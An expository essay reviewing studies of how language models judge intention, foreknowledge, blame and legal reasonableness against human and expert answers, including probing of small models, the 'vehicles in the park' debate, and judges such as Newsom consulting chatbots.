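The first tests of how language models judge intention, knowledge and blame were direct copies of psychology experiments. In 2023, Almeida and colleagues ran eight studies of moral and legal judgment on four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. The models tended to exaggerate effects found in people and to give less varied answers than people do. These results are out of date, because developers have since replaced all four models several times.

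In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a far larger test, in which they asked 32 models 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. For each question, the model rates how responsible one person in a story is for a bad outcome, or how much blame that person deserves, by answering *no*, *low*, *medium* or *high*.

About five-eighths of the questions come from invented scenarios, such as a driving test in which a cyclist is injured, a restaurant meal that triggers an allergy, or a gunman who shoots because a superior ordered it. The others come from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had a language model rewrite these posts as short, neutral stories.

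Two social psychologists, working independently, supplied the correct answers. They agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and the researchers discarded the rest, which probably made the test easier. The answers are also the moral judgments of two people who were not applying a statute.

Five dimensions from psychological theories of blame underlie the stories. They resemble legal concepts without matching them:

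| Dimension | What it records | Closest legal idea |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Whether the person did the act deliberately | A deliberate act, which is not the same as purpose to cause harm |
| Voluntariness | Whether the person was free of orders, threats and pressure | Defences such as duress |
| Foreknowledge | Whether the person foresaw the outcome, or should have | Knowledge, recklessness and negligence combined |
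| Controllability | Whether the person could in practice have prevented the outcome | The physical ability to act that liability for an omission requires |
| Obligation | Whether the person had a duty to prevent the outcome | The legal duty that liability for an omission requires |

In the artillery story, the general does not know about the workers, but the platoon leader who picks the target and the soldier who carries out the order do. All three act deliberately, so all three have "intention" in the study's sense. Only the platoon leader and the soldier have foreknowledge, and the soldier acts under orders.

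A criminal court would judge the case differently. If the platoon leader and the soldier were practically certain that the shells would injure the workers, both acted with knowledge. The order may excuse the soldier, but it doesn't change what he knew. The general gave his command deliberately, but nothing in the story suggests that he wanted to hurt anyone. It never occurred to him that anyone might be inside, so he was at worst negligent, and only if he should have checked.

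The researchers scored the models on accuracy and rank correlation. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the experts'. Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the people in a vignette matches the experts', with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. Suppose the experts rated the general *low*, the soldier *medium* and the platoon leader *high*. A model that answered *no*, *low* and *medium*, respectively, would get every label wrong but have a rank correlation of 1. A model that rated the general correctly but swapped the other two would get one label right and have a correlation of 0.5.

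xAI's Grok-4.3 performed best overall, matching the experts on 58% of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.627. It scored 60% on blame and 56% on responsibility, where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini led with 57%. The average across all 32 models was 40% on blame and 43% on responsibility. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 41% on responsibility, barely below the average model.

Exact matching is a strict test because when the correct answer is *high*, *medium* scores no better than *no*. That may explain why most models ordered people more accurately by blame than by responsibility but matched fewer of the exact labels for blame. The order may be enough for a moral opinion. In criminal law the exact level matters too, because a system that always rated murderers above careless drivers could still rate both one grade too low.

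These scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. Of the 32 models tested, 23 were open models, some of them tiny, and the commercial ones included small, cheap versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Among the open models, larger ones agreed more with the experts, as did newer ones of similar size. Accuracy on responsibility rose from 38% for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48% for Qwen3-8B.

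Changing the prompt had less effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 40% to 43%, and telling the model to analyse the five dimensions first raised it to 42%. Telling it to reconsider its first answer did not help. Listing the right considerations in a prompt does not ensure that the model will base its answer on them.

The averages also hide a weakness that matters more to lawyers. On responsibility, Grok-4.3's rank correlation was 0.67 in vignettes about people with no special authority over one another, but only 0.32 in chains of command like the artillery story. In the chain-of-command vignettes, the researchers set each person's intention, duty and freedom to act by role, and varied only what people foresaw and what they could prevent. The low correlation may come from trouble with those two factors or from a different view of how responsible superiors are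 for what their subordinates do, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-5-mini matched the experts on blame in 60% of cases where the person foresaw the outcome or should have, but in only 36% of cases where the person could not have been expected to foresee it. The law often excuses people in the second group. Grok-4.3 showed almost no such gap, at 61% and 59%. The two groups of cases also differ in other ways, and the figures don't measure whether GPT-5-mini was too harsh or too lenient. Still, the contrast between the models suggests that the difficulty is specific to particular models rather than general to language models.

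### Reading the dimensions inside a model

A model could give the right answer for a poor reason, such as blaming whoever the story mentions most. Yu and colleagues therefore examined the internal workings of five small open models, released in 2024 and 2025, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models were Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B.

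A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The researchers recorded this list at the moment when the model was about to produce its label. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

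Here z is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant, and p the probability being estimated, such as the probability that the person in the story had foreknowledge. If the hidden state had only two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p would be 73%.

For the vignettes, the researchers trained each probe on seven types of story and tested it on an eighth, so that it could not succeed by memorising details of the drowning stories, for example. Guessing would score 50%. The probes detected intention and obligation most easily, scoring nearly 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder to detect, especially in the two smallest models.

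The probes might have been picking up telltale words rather than anything the model had worked out. To check, the researchers trained another classifier on the letter patterns of the stories alone. The probes beat it at most layers in the three larger models but did less well against it in the two smallest. The probes could also read the dimensions at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They averaged 74% there, against 71% just before the answer.

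The model may not use a dimension in its judgment even if a probe can read it from the hidden state. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers pushed the hidden state in the direction that the probe associated with that dimension. In the two-number example, a push of half a unit raises the total from 1 to about 2.1 and the probability from 73% to 89%. If the model uses that direction, increasing "foreknowledge" should change some *low* answers to *medium* or *high*, and decreasing it should do the opposite.

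Because any large disturbance could change an answer, the researchers compared each push with three alternatives: no push, a push of the same size in a random direction, and a push in a direction learned from scrambled labels. A test passed only if the judgment moved as predicted on significantly more than half of the questions in each comparison.

Intention and obligation passed the test in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, when the push came 60% or 80% of the way through the layers. At the 60% point, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, question type and dimension passed. Very early or very late pushes seldom worked. Foreknowledge again had mixed results. It affected both judgments in the Llama models, but had a significant effect only on responsibility in the Qwen models. A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks the information, since the model may hold it in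 a form that a linear probe can't capture.

### Why weak foreknowledge matters

Knowledge, recklessness and negligence differ mainly in what the person foresaw, so a model that judges foresight poorly would have trouble distinguishing them. In New Hampshire, the maximum sentence is life for a knowing killing, thirty years for a reckless one and seven years for a negligent one.

The probing results can't show how serious this problem is in current systems. The five models tested were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and foreknowledge was easier to detect in the larger ones. Nobody has published the same measurements for the strongest commercial models, whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect.

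Even a probe that detected foreknowledge perfectly, as the study defines it, could not distinguish second-degree murder from negligent homicide. The study records foreknowledge only as present or absent, and counts it as present if the person foresaw the outcome *or should have*. The late driver who pushes past the cyclist, the reckless driver and the daydreaming driver therefore all get the same value.

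The study's measure of "intention" also misses a distinction at the top of the scale. A driver who steers at a hated neighbour and one who squeezes past a stranger to save time both act deliberately and foresee the death, so they get the same values for intention and foreknowledge. Yet only the first acts with the purpose of killing. Yu and colleagues say explicitly that they mean intention to act, not intention to bring about the result. Their strong findings on intention therefore show that small models track whether someone meant to act, which is usually the easier question in a criminal trial.

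### Side effects and bad outcomes

People's everyday idea of intention differs from the law's in a more systematic way. Ginther and colleagues cite the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that people tend to call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is harmful but not if it is helpful. In Knobe's best-known case, a company chairman starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but deny that he helped it intentionally if the effect is good, although his attitude is the same in both versions.

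Under the Model Penal Code, the chairman acts knowingly but not purposely in both versions. A model that learned the pattern in everyday judgments would treat the badness of a result as evidence that someone wanted it.

People sometimes judge reckless harm to be intentional. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley about a workman electrocuted during an emergency repair. The researchers varied how likely the employer thought an injury was. Even when the employer recklessly accepted a risk of only 3%, about a third of participants (35%) said that he had injured the workman intentionally.

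Outcome bias is the related error of judging the same conduct more harshly because it ended badly. The law allows results to affect the charge, since a reckless driver who hits nobody has not committed manslaughter. But results should not affect the finding about the driver's state of mind, which depends on what he was aware of before anyone was hurt. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, people chose harsher punishments when the harm was greater. That is not an error in itself, because the law does the same. It would be an error if a worse injury led people to decide that John had known instead of merely suspected.

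Whether current models share these habits is largely unknown. Yu and colleagues' benchmark can't settle the question because every story in it ends badly. A test for the side-effect effect needs matched stories in which the side effect is harmful in one and helpful in the other. A test for outcome bias needs stories in which the same conduct has different results, such as a daydreaming driver who kills a cyclist and one who misses him by a foot, and it must ask what the driver was aware of. Almeida found that models from 2023 often exaggerated human effects, which is a reason to run such tests but poor evidence about models released three years later.

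### The test that nobody seems to have run

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that compares how language models and lawyers sort cases into the Model Penal Code's four grades. This is surprising, because Shen and colleagues printed all 150 of their stories along with the definitions, and the nine professors' 84% provides a benchmark.

A high score on those stories might not show good judgment. They have been public since 2011, so they may be in a model's training data, and new stories would reduce that risk. Stories that state John's thoughts also test reading more than judgment. Shen and colleagues rotated their phrases for each state of mind because they feared that repeated wording would turn the experiment into "just a reading test", but a current model is probably good at matching "practically certain" to the definition of knowledge.

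The stories from *Decoding Guilty Minds* would be a more demanding test. Since lawyers may reasonably disagree about the middle cases, researchers could collect answers from a panel of lawyers, then check whether the model's answers fall within the panel's range and whether its errors lean towards greater blame. They could also repeat the verdict experiment, changing only the statute by adding the word "knowingly". Adding it barely changed how often human participants convicted a reckless John, from 82% to 81%. A model that applied the statute as written would acquit him in nearly every case once the word was added.

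## How well language models judge what is reasonable

Researchers have tested models on reasonableness more directly than on the four grades of fault. Two recent studies asked models and ordinary people the same questions and used the people's answers as the standard for judging the models. It therefore helps to know how people decide what is reasonable.

### Between what people do and what they should do

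When people name a "reasonable" amount of something, it tends to fall between the amount they think is usual and the amount they think is ideal. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Tobia asked 48 people for the reasonable amount of 20 things, such as calories eaten in a day or books read in a year, and compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and ideal amounts from an earlier study. The reasonable amount fell between the other two for 17 of the 20 things, compared with about a third expected by chance.

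The pattern also appeared when participants imagined themselves on a jury and when the questions came from real legal disputes. Participants thought that shops accept returns for four weeks on average and that six weeks would be ideal, and they put the legally reasonable period at five. The two old readings of "reasonable", as what people usually do and as what they ought to do, predicted the answers better together than either did alone.

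*The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 2,351 people in ten countries. Across 33 questions, the median reasonable amount lay between the average and the ideal, or tied with one of them, at least 85% of the time in nine of the countries. In India, it did so only 30% of the time, no better than chance. Indian participants also gave a higher figure for the ideal share of bullied schoolchildren than for the actual share, which may point to a problem with the translation or the sample. Counting ties as successes favours the theory. Without them, the share falls to just under half in Lithuania but stays above half in the other eight countries that had reached 85%.

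What these countries share is a way of reaching a number, and the numbers themselves differ.

| Question | Country | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud events a year at a field near homes | Italy | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| | United States | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | Germany | 36 | 48 | 55 |
| | United States | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Negligence cases raise the different question of whether somebody should have taken a particular precaution. Jaeger gave 99 people four invented lawsuits to decide. In one, a man suffers burns in a road accident that would not have hurt him if a transport company had bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides. Jaeger varied whether 10% or 90% of others in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution, and whether it was worth its cost under the Hand formula. The share of others who would have taken the precaution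 strongly affected the verdicts, but whether it was worth its cost made no significant difference. A second experiment, which made the two contrasts similar in size, gave the same result.

Tobia and colleagues note that the jury instruction in these experiments defined negligence as "the lack of ordinary care", which may have steered people towards custom. They add that real instructions use similar wording and rarely, if ever, mention the Hand formula. Legal training can also reverse the result. When Jaeger tried the materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all applied the cost test. Language models are trained on economics textbooks as well as everyday arguments about carelessness, so it was hard to predict which their answers would reflect.

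### Three experiments repeated with models

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the first of these negligence experiments and two other experiments with language models, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The study tested eight models from 2025: GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Max and Mistral Medium. The negligence experiment included seven of them.

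Arbel treated each session with a model as a separate participant. Sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, so a model couldn't adjust its answer to one version of a story to fit its answer to another. In half of the sessions in the negligence experiment, Arbel also gave the model a persona, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner who leans Democrat. Arbel counted a model as matching people if its answers shifted in the same direction as theirs when a detail changed, and treated the size of the shift as secondary.

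The negligence score combines each participant's verdict and their confidence in it on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much each fact raised that score.

| Fact | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% take the precaution, not 10% | 5.0 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

Like people, the models gave more weight to common practice than to the Hand formula. With personas, six of the seven did so, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel finds this striking because law books give the Hand formula more weight and treat custom as evidence of reasonable care that does not settle the matter. On this view, models that merely recited the books would have favored the formula, so they must have learned from how people actually argue about carelessness.

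The effect sizes make that conclusion less secure. People gave custom about 4.5 times as much weight as cost. The models gave it 2.2 times as much with personas and only 1.3 times as much without them, in their ordinary role as assistants. Arbel suggests that people may care about cost more than a sample of 99 could reveal. That can explain only part of the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect of cost on people's judgments ends at about 2.6 points, below the models' 4.4. The jury instruction also raises doubt, because if the models received its original wording, a model that simply followed the phrase "ordinary care" would also have favoured custom.

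In the second experiment, first run by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, a shop clerk lies to a customer. The customer wants reward points for a trip and plans to give whatever he buys to charity. In one version, the clerk passes off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but falsely says the purchase will earn points. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how fully the customer had consented and how much the lie mattered to him.

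| Rating | Who answered | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered | People | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| | Models | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| How far he consented | People | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| | Models | 2.1 | 2.4 |

People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented *more* when he heard it. Seven of the eight models reproduced the first judgment, and seven reproduced the second. But people placed the customer who lost his points above the middle of the consent scale, whereas the models placed him near the bottom. The traditional legal view is that a lie about something important to the buyer cancels consent, so a judge who asked these models whether the customer had consented would have received an answer closer to that view than to the public's. Arbel suspects that safety training makes models reluctant to find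 consent where there was deception, but the experiment can't confirm this.

In the third experiment, a consumer discovers a $2.99 fee on every payment. The seller had promised, in person and on a flyer, that there would be no fee, but the fine print allows one. Lay people in the original study thought that a court would probably enforce the fee, that the consumer had only partly consented to it, and that it was unfair. All eight models also rated enforcement highest, consent second and fairness lowest.

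Lay people and legally trained participants had given the same order, so the order doesn't show which group's views the models reflect. Arbel therefore measured how far each model's three average ratings were from each group's. Five models were closer to the lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the legally trained participants. Eight coin tosses would produce at least five heads more than a third of the time, so the five-to-three split is weak evidence that models reflect the views of ordinary consumers.

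The consent result, on which seven of eight models agreed, looks stronger, since coin tosses would do as well only 3.5% of the time. But models learn from overlapping text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight unrelated people. The models may also have been trained on the original studies, all published before 2025. Starting a new session clears the memory of other sessions but not what a model learned in training. Arbel accepts that some leakage of this kind remains possible.

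### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) gave 26 models 25 short questions that call for a number instead of a verdict. They also recruited 500 people for comparison, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts while the others gave ideal ones. The questions, 13 of which came from Tobia's research, are posed without describing a scenario. One is how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, and another is how many days the government can detain an immigrant to remove them from the country.

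The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every question twenty times, giving a number without any reasoning, as instructed. The people took under seven minutes on average to finish the whole survey, or about 16 seconds per question, whereas a jury would hear evidence and argue about it before deciding.

Patel and colleagues compared the two sets of answers with three statistical tests:

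- The *Brown–Forsythe test* compares spread. It measures how far each answer lies from the middle answer of its own group, and then whether people or models stray further. The two differed on 20 of the 25 questions.
- The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* picks up any difference in the overall pattern. For every possible number, it compares the share of people who answered at or below that number with the share of model answers that did, and takes the largest gap. The patterns differed on 23 questions. For a lawyer's hourly fee, the largest gap was 75 percentage points.
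- The *Brunner–Munzel test* shows which side tends to give larger numbers. It estimates how often a model answer picked at random would exceed a human answer picked at random, with ties counting as half. A result of 50% means that neither side runs higher. The sides differed on 19 questions, and for immigrant detention the figure was 94%.

Only two questions showed no difference on any test. One was about construction delays, and the other was about how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before somebody should report them.

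These counts exaggerate the disagreement. With hundreds of answers on each side, the tests can detect small differences, and they treat twenty runs of one model as twenty separate respondents. The largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reached 50 points on only four questions. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models tracked people fairly well, because most of their answers stayed within the human range. But that is easy when people disagree widely, and some of the medians are far apart.

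| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues see signs here that models favour governments and companies, although they did not design the questions to test for that. Another possibility is that the models reproduced legal rules. The US Immigration and Nationality Act sets a 90-day period for removing a person after a final removal order, and California's Civil Code presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, the figure that nearly all the models gave. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that answers to such questions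 exist in the training data, but both statutes are probably in it. If the 90-day answer came from the Act, it matches that rule but is a poor estimate of public opinion, since it is nine times what people thought reasonable.

Most models also agreed closely on other questions. They tended to answer $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park and zero for a technology company's yearly data breaches. On the permit question, the median distance of answers from the group's own median was $75 for people and $0 for models. But models varied more than people on immigrant detention, where the same measure was 60 days for models and 8 for people.

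### Whose judgments the models resemble

Patel and colleagues also checked which groups of people the models most resembled. They put the answers to all 25 questions on a common scale and computed the cosine similarity between the models' answers and each group's. This measure is 1 when two sets of answers have the same proportions and lower when they diverge. The models were closer to men than to women, to white people than to others, to people aged 45 and over than to younger ones, and to people with a bachelor's degree than to those without.

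All four differences are small. The largest is between graduates, whose average similarity is 0.706, and everybody else, at 0.687. If one simulated comparison were picked at random from each group, the graduates' would be closer to the models about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. For men and women the figure is about 53%. The differences are highly statistically significant, but the researchers calculated them from thousands of random samples of the same survey, and with enough samples even a trivial difference becomes significant.

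The human groups disagreed little, differing significantly on only three questions. Graduates accepted higher hourly fees for lawyers, and the models of all six developers were closer to the graduates on that question. Men gave higher interest rates for a loan than women did, and the models of four developers were closer to the men. Men also gave higher prices for the demonstration permit, but the models were not reliably closer to either men or women. White respondents made up nearly three-quarters of those who gave reasonable amounts, so the comparison by ethnicity combines several small groups that may not agree with one another.

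### What agreement with the public would prove

If a future model reproduced public opinion exactly, its value to a court would depend on what the court meant by "reasonable". Arbel sorts legal tests by whether they describe people, set a norm for them, or do both. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer depends mainly on what consumers think, so an accurate model of their opinions would come close to answering that question.

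The public may fall short of a norm that the law sets. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without reliable radios, the defendant argued that common practice should decide whether a radio was necessary. Judge Learned Hand disagreed, holding that some precautions are so essential that even "their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". English lawyers traditionally picture the reasonable person as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus. The UK Supreme Court went further than Hand in 2014 when, as Tobia recounts, Lord Reed said that evidence from the real passengers would be irrelevant, even if a party could prove that they were reasonable, because the court applies a legal standard. A perfect simulation of the passengers would be irrelevant for the same reason.

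In cases like *The T.J. Hooper*, where nearly everyone in a trade skips a precaution, the models of 2025 might do worse than the public. When given personas, they reacted to custom about twice as strongly as people did, so they would probably give it too much weight even by lay standards.

Public opinion also contains errors such as outcome bias. Tobia and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which mock jurors assessed how a therapist had handled a possibly dangerous patient. When told that the patient had later become violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 6% when told that there had been no violence. A model that matched these jurors perfectly would share their bias.

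Most negligence cases need both kinds of judgment. In a survey of more than 600 US law professors, 84% accepted or leaned towards custom as a consideration in deciding what is reasonable, compared with 70% for what is good or fair and 40% for efficiency. A model could match people's median answers without weighing custom against fairness as they do, which matters to anyone who holds this mixed view. Patel and colleagues asked the models only for reasonable amounts. A better test would also ask separately for the average and ideal amounts, and check whether the reasonable amount falls between them.

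### When many views become one number

A model that always gives the most common answer can match people's median judgment without showing how much they disagree. That disagreement matters in law because a US judge has to know whether reasonable minds could differ on the question of reasonable care before leaving it to a jury.

Suppose 20% of the public would find 24 hours' notice from a landlord too short. A random jury of twelve would include at least one of them 93% of the time (1 − 0.8¹²), and the other jurors would have to hear that person's reasons. If a model answers 24 hours in every run, its users can't tell from its answers that some people disagree. Running it more often doesn't help, and consulting models from other developers helps little if they also answer 24 hours. The figure doesn't suit every country either, since the median answer among Germans in the study by Tobia and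 colleagues was 48 hours.

Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a legal standard like a rule. A fixed figure has advantages, but a legislature that wants one can set it after a public debate. If courts relied on models that all gave the same figure, that figure would work as a rule even though nobody had adopted it.

The questions included no circumstances that could have justified a different answer, so the evidence doesn't show that models would apply such a figure in every case. A model that gives 24 hours as reasonable notice for repairs in general might well rate ten minutes as reasonable when water is coming through the ceiling.

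### Models as a check on judges

Arbel proposes that judges consult language models to check their own intuitions, much as they consult dictionaries, but not that models decide cases. The main example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), about a television advertisement that offered prizes for Pepsi points, including a fighter jet worth $23 million. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed a claim to the jet because, in her view, no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer. The advertisement was aimed at teenagers, and a federal judge working alone has no obvious way to know how teenagers understood it.

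Better evidence is expensive. Arbel cites industry estimates that a mock trial can cost as much as $60,000, while simulated participants cost very little. Cheap evidence of public opinion would also make judges more candid. A judge who rules that "no reasonable person" could hold a view that many people do hold may still have good reasons, but would have to defend the ruling as a policy choice instead of presenting it as a fact about people.

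The *PepsiCo* case also shows where the method is weakest. The judge had to decide whether *any* reasonable person could have taken the offer seriously, so the minority view was the one that mattered. When models give nearly uniform answers, consulting one could make an overconfident judge more confident. Arbel reports no experiment on the advertisement, and the case is so well known that a model might repeat the judgment. Showing an unfamiliar advertisement to both teenagers and models would be a fairer test.

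Judges would also have to choose a model and a prompt. Mistral Medium matched people most closely on negligence, and Grok-4-Fast did on consent. Giving the models personas brought them closer to people on the cost of precautions but moved them further away on custom. A judge with a new question can't tell which model and prompt to trust without the survey of real people that the model was supposed to replace. Arbel recommends checking models against surveys and focus groups when the stakes are high, which gives up much of the saving in those cases.

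Arbel wants to use language models to correct for the narrow outlook of highly educated judges, but the models that Patel and colleagues tested lean slightly towards the views of older, educated white men. This bias is too small to make the exercise worthless. However, feminist scholars have long complained that the "reasonable person" is really a reasonable man, and a model that favours majority views could repeat the problem. Arbel concedes this and suggests regular audits and personas from minority groups, but warns that simulations become less accurate as a persona combines more characteristics, and that they can't replace talking to the people concerned. Attitudes also change after a model's training ends, so an old model may not reflect current public views.

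A party to a lawsuit could also try many prompts and show the court only the most favourable result. Arbel would address this by having courts disclose the model, the prompt and any personas, and letting both sides challenge them and propose alternatives, as they can with a court-appointed expert.

Arbel considers the models better at showing what matters to people than how much it matters, which suits some tasks better than others. A regulator choosing between two warning labels mainly needs to know which one people will find clearer, and can test the winner on real consumers before adopting it. But a judge deciding whether reasonable people could disagree needs to know roughly how many do, and on several of the 25 questions the models' answers barely differed.

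## How language models apply vague legal words, and how stable their answers are

Courts have to judge whether a scooter is a "vehicle", whether a broken levee causes a "flood", and whether a robber who points a gun has "physically restrained" the cashier, as well as what is "reasonable". Since 2024, several American judges and scholars have asked language models such questions. Critics who repeated or reworded the questions often got different answers.

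### No vehicles in the park

In 1958, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He thought the rule plainly covered a car, but other cases are open to argument. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999), an essay on the example, lists an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair among them. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases, surrounded by a margin where competent speakers disagree. He later called this open texture. Careful drafting can shrink the margin but never remove it, because nobody can foresee everything people will bring to a park.

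In marginal cases, a judge can't reach the answer by logic alone. If a bicycle is a vehicle, a rule that bans vehicles bans bicycles, but whether a bicycle is a vehicle is the point in dispute. The judge has to choose, and Hart thought that a sensible choice depends on the aims of the rule. There is a good case for counting bicycles as vehicles if the town wanted to protect small children from collisions, but not if it wanted to keep out noise and fumes.

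The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied that purpose matters in the core too. He asked about a military truck from the Second World War that stands on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think that the memorial breaks the rule. Somebody who knew only the word "vehicle", and nothing about the park, could not notice the difficulty. Researchers who test a model therefore have to decide how much of the setting to describe in the prompt.

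### Why lawmakers choose vague words

Legislatures sometimes choose vague words deliberately. Writing a standard instead of a rule leaves the hard cases to a court that will know their facts. Vague words also make evasion harder, since a seller can get around a list of banned devices by offering one that isn't on it. And legislators who disagree about the hard cases can sometimes agree only on a word that leaves them open.

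Vague wording is less acceptable in criminal law. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, courts strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it guides police and prosecutors so little that they can enforce it as they please. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police arrest "rogues and vagabonds" and people "wandering or strolling around" without a lawful purpose. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down part of the sentencing statute it later interpreted in *Borden*. That part counted a felony as violent if it involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury", and judges had to estimate the risk from an imagined typical version of the crime instead of from what the defendant had done.

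A statute isn't void just because it contains a vague word. In *Johnson*, the Court saw nothing wrong with asking whether a defendant's actual conduct created a "substantial risk", as the definition of recklessness requires. Requiring intent or knowledge can also help save a vague statute, because someone who means to do what it forbids has less reason to complain of a lack of warning.

### What a model counts as a vehicle

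Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, put Hart's example to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model. They compared its answers with a 2020 survey in which Tobia asked more than 2,800 English speakers whether buses, bicycles, roller skates and other objects were vehicles. They ran each prompt 100 times and chose this model over the newer GPT-4 because they wanted a spread of answers instead of a single best one.

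They tried four kinds of prompt. One asked the survey question directly, another asked for reasoning first, and a third asked what percentage of people would call the object a vehicle. The fourth, which worked best, asked how many people would do so on a seven-point scale from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), the most detailed critique of this kind of research, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein point out that the other three prompts produced results significantly different from the survey's.

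A match between a model's answers and survey results is less impressive when researchers have tried several prompts and kept the one that fitted. Pruss and Allen (2025) object in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that Engel and McAdams chose an outcome they regarded as correct and then engineered the questions to recreate it. A stricter test would fix the prompt first, then try it on other words and compare the answers with surveys that nobody had used to tune it.

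Johannes Kruse has proposed a "locked" prompt that users cannot adjust. Kruse used GPT-4o to simulate all 2,835 participants in Tobia's survey, with realistic demographic profiles, and found no significant difference between the simulated and real answers. This is a better result than GPT-3.5's, but it concerns the same word and the same survey, which has been public since 2020. Finding no significant difference also does not prove that there is none.

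Even if a model's answers perfectly matched people's judgements of what counts as a vehicle, they would not settle whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers Fuller's example of a truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. Engel and McAdams recognised that the setting matters, and went on to tell the model which of five rules the word appeared in, or which of six purposes the rule served.

### Trampolines, robbers and a dog in a hot car

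James Snell had an insurance policy that covered liability arising from "landscaping", and he had installed an in-ground trampoline, allegedly without due care. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a federal appeals court resolved the case without deciding what "landscaping" meant. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom suggested that judges consider asking language models what such words mean. According to Grimmelmann and colleagues, one of his clerks had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes.

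Newsom's main reason was that models learn from an enormous range of everyday writing, so they should reflect how ordinary people use words. He also thought they were cheap, open to everyone and fairly transparent, since a judge can publish the prompts and the answers. By contrast, judges rarely explain why they picked one dictionary over another. He insisted that no judge should apply a model's definition mechanically to the facts.

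A few months later, Newsom tried again in *United States v. Deleon*. The sentence for armed robbery is longer if the robber "physically restrained" someone, and Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question about that phrase ten times each. According to FindLaw, every answer from ChatGPT and Claude mentioned physical force, physical means or physical barriers, and Gemini's answers conveyed much the same idea. On that reading, Deleon had not physically restrained the cashier, but the court still applied the longer sentence.

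In 2025, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia consulted ChatGPT about a fact and whether people commonly know it, rather than about the meaning of a word. A woman had left her dog in a car for over an hour on a hot day, and the majority overturned her conviction for cruelty because the prosecution had not proved that this would harm the dog. Deahl, dissenting, thought the danger was common knowledge. ChatGPT's answer was an unqualified yes when he asked whether it was harmful, but only "it depends" when he asked about a German shepherd left out in the cold. He conceded that ChatGPT is not a good proxy for common knowledge, but still thought its answer supported his view.

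Judges outside the United States have also used chatbots to interpret the law. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from Colombia, India and Pakistan.

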